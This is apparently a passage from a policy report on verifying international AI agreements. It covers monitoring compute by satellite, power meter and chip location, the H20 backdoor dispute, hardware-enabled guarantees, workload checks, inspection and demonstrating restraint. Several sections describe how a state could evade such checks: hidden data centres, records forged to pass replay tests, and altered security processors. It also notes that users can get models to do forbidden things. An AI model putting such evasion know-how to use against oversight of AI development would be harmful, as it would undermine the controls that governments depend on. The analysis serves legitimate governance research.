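The government also has to believe what it learns. A rival might open ten data centres to inspectors and hide an eleventh. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that a state can easily prove an ability by demonstrating it, but can hardly prove that it has no secret team or site.

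States would therefore keep spying to check the agreed information, and the proposals assume they will. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) includes national intelligence agencies among its six layers of verification, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from such agencies. So verification would probably redirect some spying without ending it. An agency that knew what the declared clusters were training would look for undeclared ones instead, for example by spying on chip suppliers and construction firms.

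An agreement can also make some spying acceptable. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means they used to check each other's compliance. But the treaty did not require either state to let the other into its computers, and a satellite, unlike an intruder in a computer system, cannot damage what it photographs.

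If verification reduced spying, each remaining intrusion might look more like preparation for sabotage. In the earlier worked example, 50 of every 1,000 intrusions in a calm year were preparation for sabotage and 950 were spying. Suppose verification removed 400 of the spying cases. Investigators would then find persistent access in 40 cases of preparation and 220 of spying, so the chance that such a discovery meant preparation for sabotage would rise from 9.5 to about 15 per cent. If verification also reassured the rival enough to halve its preparation for sabotage, the chance would instead be about 8 per cent. The benefit therefore depends on whether verification reduces the motive for sabotage as well as for spying.

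### Revealing enough without revealing too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, although both would save money by doing so, because monitoring that would catch cheating can also weaken the inspected state. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Fear of secret cheating is not a full explanation, according to the paper, because a state can always let the other side inspect. But sometimes no amount of monitoring reveals enough to catch cheating without exposing so much that it weakens the inspected state.

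After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it did so because it thought the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which navies could count through ordinary espionage.

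Large data centres are hard to hide, so counting them is much easier than finding out whether their owners are keeping a promise about AI. A battleship's size and guns showed roughly what it could do, but the same data centre can train a weather model one month and a hacking model the next.

How much a state loses by admitting inspectors depends on what its rival already knows. Harack and colleagues observe that if spies have already obtained everything an inspector might learn by accident, the inspector does no further harm. As AI companies with weak security improve their defences, they will have more secrets that an inspector could expose, so their governments may become less willing to let inspectors in.

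In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that rivals may become more willing to sign agreements when a change of leadership or social unrest makes the future uncertain. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to accept light monitoring, while those that expected deception demand intensive checks. The United States and China look more like states that expect deception, so the lightest methods may not satisfy them.

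### What a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues consider agreements on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They divide the task into four questions:

- Did the developer really use its chips as it declared?
- Did the declared models, data and code comply with the agreed rules?
- Did the developer also use its known data centres for something it did not declare?
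- Does the state have hidden data centres?

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation its rival is least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the state will build a hidden data centre. More checks at declared sites would then make little difference.

### Satellites and power meters

Satellites can photograph a building site, and infrared cameras can detect the heat that a data centre gives off. Both methods are available now and need no permission. But they show very little of what the chips are computing, and Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods. A state could also try to evade them by building underground or under water, or by spreading one training job over many small sites. However, few companies know how to build a data centre under water, and hiring one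 would create witnesses.

Power meters inside a data centre are more informative. Inspectors would estimate how much electricity the declared job should use and compare this with the readings. An owner who was secretly running a second job might claim that breakdowns had left the chips idle during those hours, and large clusters do lose a lot of time to breakdowns. The readings could expose the false claim, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones.

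The main weakness is imprecision. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent error could hide the work of 5,000, enough for a large project as Baker and colleagues define it. One sensor per chip would reduce the error but require millions of devices, while one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Engineers also still need a reliable way to predict how much power a given job should use.

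Power meters used to verify compliance can also reveal information about a company's AI work. Patterns in power use can help distinguish training a model from running it for users, so a rival with detailed readings could learn when a company had started a new training job.

### Counting and locating chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. Inspectors could follow a random sample of these chips from the factory to the data centre and then to destruction, using cameras, visits and serial numbers that are hard to forge. This would make it harder to gather enough chips for a hidden cluster.

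The method would miss chips from a secret factory, and someone would have to locate the millions of chips already in use when it began. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, shipped nearly 4 million for data centres in 2023 alone. Harack and colleagues add that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement would have to cover those cards or limit what they can do.

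A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip replies using a secret key stored inside, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. To fake a nearer location, the cheat would have to extract the key and put it in another device close to the server.

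A rival could use a list of chip locations to target cyberattacks or missile strikes. A company might accept this risk, but an army that depends on the chips probably would not. Harack and colleagues suggest putting some military chips in sealed containers with monitoring equipment and moving them to undisclosed places. Inspectors could then check what the chips were doing without knowing where they were.

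#### The H20 dispute

China has already treated the prospect of location checks as a security threat. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks of "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the chip. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

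Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. He distinguished it from optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and both China and Nvidia had commercial motives, China to discourage purchases of American chips and Nvidia to deny the charge. The suspicion still had some basis. A location check needs only a key and a way to reply, and it does not have to read the owner's data or stop the chip. But the owner cannot easily confirm that the software does nothing else, or that a later update will not add other functions.

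US policy gave Chinese officials further grounds for concern. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips under export control. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring the idea. In August, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were added to the shipments rather than designed into the chips, but that might not reassure a Chinese buyer.

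Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. That December, Nvidia described optional location software and said it planned to publish the source code of the part that runs on customers' machines. This partly answers China's objection, because owners could inspect the code and decline to use the software, but smugglers would also decline to use it.

A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. A chip in a permitted country would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet, so a government that wanted to limit such remote use would also need information about customers.

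### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Besides reporting its location, a chip could issue signed certificates stating which code and data produced a model. This would combine two existing security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing lets two parties run a program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. A stricter version would block any job that broke the rules.

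*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a separate security processor to each AI device. This processor could confirm what the chip had done and restrict what the chip would do, under rules the parties could update. In principle, a state could prove it had followed the rules without revealing its models.

Existing chips are probably not secure enough for this. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 weaknesses in a group of Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the confidential computing already available in leading chips,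 but agree that designing new features and getting them into widespread use would take years.

Persuading a rival that the security processor is not itself a tool for spying or sabotage is even harder. Nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Aarne and Petrie note that people have suspected the NSA of weakening two encryption standards, and that even a published design might conceal a similar flaw. They suggest that rivals could design the processor together. If the rivals could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different answers. This would stop either side from secretly approving a forbidden job, but it might let one side disable the other's devices by making its own processor give the wrong answer.

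Inspectors could test a random sample of finished devices, but how well this works depends on how many devices an attacker needs. If inspectors examine a proportion p of the devices, the chance that they pick at least one of n altered devices is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In an example from Aarne and Petrie, inspectors test one device in a thousand. If an attacker has altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. That is a useful deterrent against a state that needs many altered devices to train a forbidden model in secret. But an attacker may need only one altered device to steal a finished model, and the inspectors would have a 0.1 per cent chance of picking it.

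Somebody could misuse the controls that let a chip block forbidden work to block legitimate work as well. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Even so, a government that feared sabotage would have to accept a mechanism that could stop its own AI projects.

### Workload checks on trusted equipment

Inspectors could avoid relying on a rival's chips by attaching separate devices to the cables between the chips. Harack and colleagues describe such a system. While a model is training, the devices record the traffic between chips and produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that are tied to the exact content of the data but don't reveal it. The developer later brings the complete data and program code to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected. The commitments show whether these records are genuine. The inspecting state's programs then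 test the records, and only a brief result leaves the building.

One way inspectors can check a developer's training records is to repeat parts of the training and see whether they produce the same checkpoints. If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of its records and inspectors repeat 60 randomly chosen segments, they have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one false segment. However, researchers have found that a developer might invent records that pass this test without doing the training, so inspectors would need further tests for forgeries.

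Honest records may also fail verification, because some chips miscalculate without warning and large calculations do not always give exactly the same answer twice. Demanding a perfect match would lead inspectors to accuse honest developers, but a cheat could exploit any margin they allowed. Without an agreed way to handle ambiguous results, a faulty chip could start a dispute between governments. Baker and colleagues recommend first requesting an explanation, then moving to closer inspection, a temporary pause or limited penalties only if doubts remain.

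The recording devices are also a security risk. Baker and colleagues warn that their makers could hide functions for espionage or sabotage in them. They recommend using simple, published designs that both sides can inspect, and keeping the devices off the internet so that nobody can send a command to all of them at once. The neutral data centre would need even stronger protection, since it would hold both rivals' code and models, and any third country's intelligence service would want access to it.

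Researchers disagree about how soon verification could be ready. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install external devices after as little as several months of concentrated work, and that states could check what happens in data centres within a few years. Baker and colleagues consider most of the necessary techniques unfinished and expect cheats to be able to evade them until research advances. The strongest devices would also require changes to the equipment that links AI chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes exercises in which testers play a state trying to cheat, which would help to settle the disagreement.

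In a pilot, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. The participants wanted the pilot to succeed, but a rival state might not.

### Inspectors, staff and whistleblowers

On-site inspection requires the least new technology. Inspectors can count machines, compare a building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring devices. They can also interview employees. A large secret project would probably need many people, any of whom might report it if they could do so safely. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

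A state could still cheat by using a small, loyal team. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know what a project is doing. Inspectors also see things unrelated to compliance, including research methods, and an inspector who is a spy can use the visit to recruit employees. Hosts can accompany inspectors and limit their questions, as they do in nuclear inspections, but these limits may also help a state that is cheating.

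Governments can make inspection easier by keeping AI data centres away from secret military sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend. An inspector who came to count chips would then be less likely to see a new weapon.

### Applying the trade-off to three methods

Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to show when a state will keep a promise not to arm. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the condition for a deal without inspections is

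[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects the effort if it has not yet succeeded. S is the value of avoiding an arms race or war, which the deal can use to reward good behaviour. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side measures the expected loss to a cheating state, because the other state withdraws the reward if it detects the effort or the effort succeeds and becomes obvious. The right side measures the temptation to cheat.

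Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 60, k is 1 and S is 10. The temptation is then 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5, so the expected loss must be at least 5.

Monitoring that requires access also exposes the inspected state. E is the military value of what the inspecting state learns. Unless the deal leaves the inspecting state at least E better off, that state will gain more by breaking the deal and exploiting what it learned. This leaves at most S − E to reward the inspected state. The table applies this simplified version of the model to three methods, with invented values for τ and E.

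| Method | What else it reveals | Chance of detection (τ) | Value of what it exposes (E) | Cheat's expected loss | Enough to deter cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Little that spies could not already see | 0.2 | 0 | 2.8 | No |
| Inspectors with free access to code and models | Research methods, weaknesses in security, military uses | 0.8 | 5 | 4.1 | No |
| Workload checks in a neutral data centre | Limited results, plus anything that leaks | 0.6 | 2 | 5.1 | Just |

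Satellites detect too little to make the deal work, and unrestricted inspectors expose too much. Workload checks succeed only by a small margin, which a small leak could eliminate. If a hidden function in the equipment raised E from 2 to 3, the cheat's expected loss would fall to about 4.5 and the deal would no longer work.

The stakes matter even more than the method. A government that expected advanced AI to bring lasting dominance might put G at 100. The temptation would then rise to 9, and none of the three methods would be enough. Even certain detection that exposed nothing would produce an expected loss of only 10. Verification would therefore work best for governments that see little value in the race, which are also the governments that need it least.

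*AI Verification* (Harack 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. In the model, such tools would reduce E while keeping τ high, but they would not reduce the temptation to cheat.

### Inspection under the threat of sabotage

Supporters of the MAIM thesis want more transparency for a different reason. A state that threatens to sabotage dangerous AI projects needs to know which ones are dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that governments don't have to rely on spying alone and can avoid disrupting ordinary AI services. The proposal is modeled on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory.

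Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which would examine code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the project was building a destabilising model. The owners could erase an AI inspector after it reported, whereas a human inspector might remember or leak what they saw. But someone would have to build the AI inspector, and a rival might tamper with it before the owners gave it access to their most valuable systems.

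In Coe and Vaynman's account, Saddam's government feared inspections because the United States was trying to overthrow it. Similarly, if a state that has announced it may sabotage AI projects requested inspections, it would be asking its rival to reveal the targets. Even an inspection that found nothing wrong would help the inspecting state plan an attack, so the rival has good reason to refuse. Under MAIM, refusing could look like evidence of a bid for dominance.

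Inspections might therefore look less like reconnaissance if the two states first promised not to attack each other's AI development, as Mazarr proposes. Even then, an inspection agreement might not last. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, each accusing the other of violations.

### Showing restraint

An inspector may be able to establish that a state is building a very powerful AI system, but not how the state will use it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that the United States might not need international cooperation if it kept its lead through export controls and strong security. A rival that feared domination would find this alarming, and stronger security would leave it knowing less about American AI development.

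In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reduce the risk of a preventive attack by persuading rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it strong enough to do so. They accept that AI may never give one country such power, but a rival might still act out of fear that it will.

A promise made today would have to hold even after other countries could no longer punish the United States for breaking it. American leaders might also change, or become more aggressive once they could dominate other countries.

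Spending money to show good intentions does not solve this, because a government that planned to dominate others later would also pay to avoid a preventive attack, and would have more to gain than a peaceful one. Patell and Guest therefore see more promise in costs that a state can recover only by keeping its word. The United States could place many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the loss might seem trivial compared with the benefits of dominance, and that a state strong enough to dominate others might take the chips back by force. The arrangement would also create new targets, since a third country's hackers might trick the host into destroying the chips, or steal the models running on them.

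The United States could make a stronger commitment by building only AI systems that would be unable to help conquer another country, or that would refuse to. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone knows how to do this reliably, because users can often make models do things their developers have forbidden. Rivals would also have to verify that no secret system existed and that nobody had later retrained the approved ones. In February 2026, Patell and Guest described the technology for such checks as being at a fairly early stage.

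Patell and Guest suggest more modest steps for the near future. The US government could hold regular talks with rivals, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes and secret weapons programmes. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Patell and Guest think no single step would be enough, but several together might be.

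The steps need not remove all doubt. Suppose a rival's leaders put the chance that the United States would threaten their country's survival at 20 per cent, and would consider a preventive attack only above 15 per cent. Steps that lowered their estimate to 10 per cent would be enough to keep them from considering one. But some steps could raise the estimate. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to think the United States was close to having such weapons.
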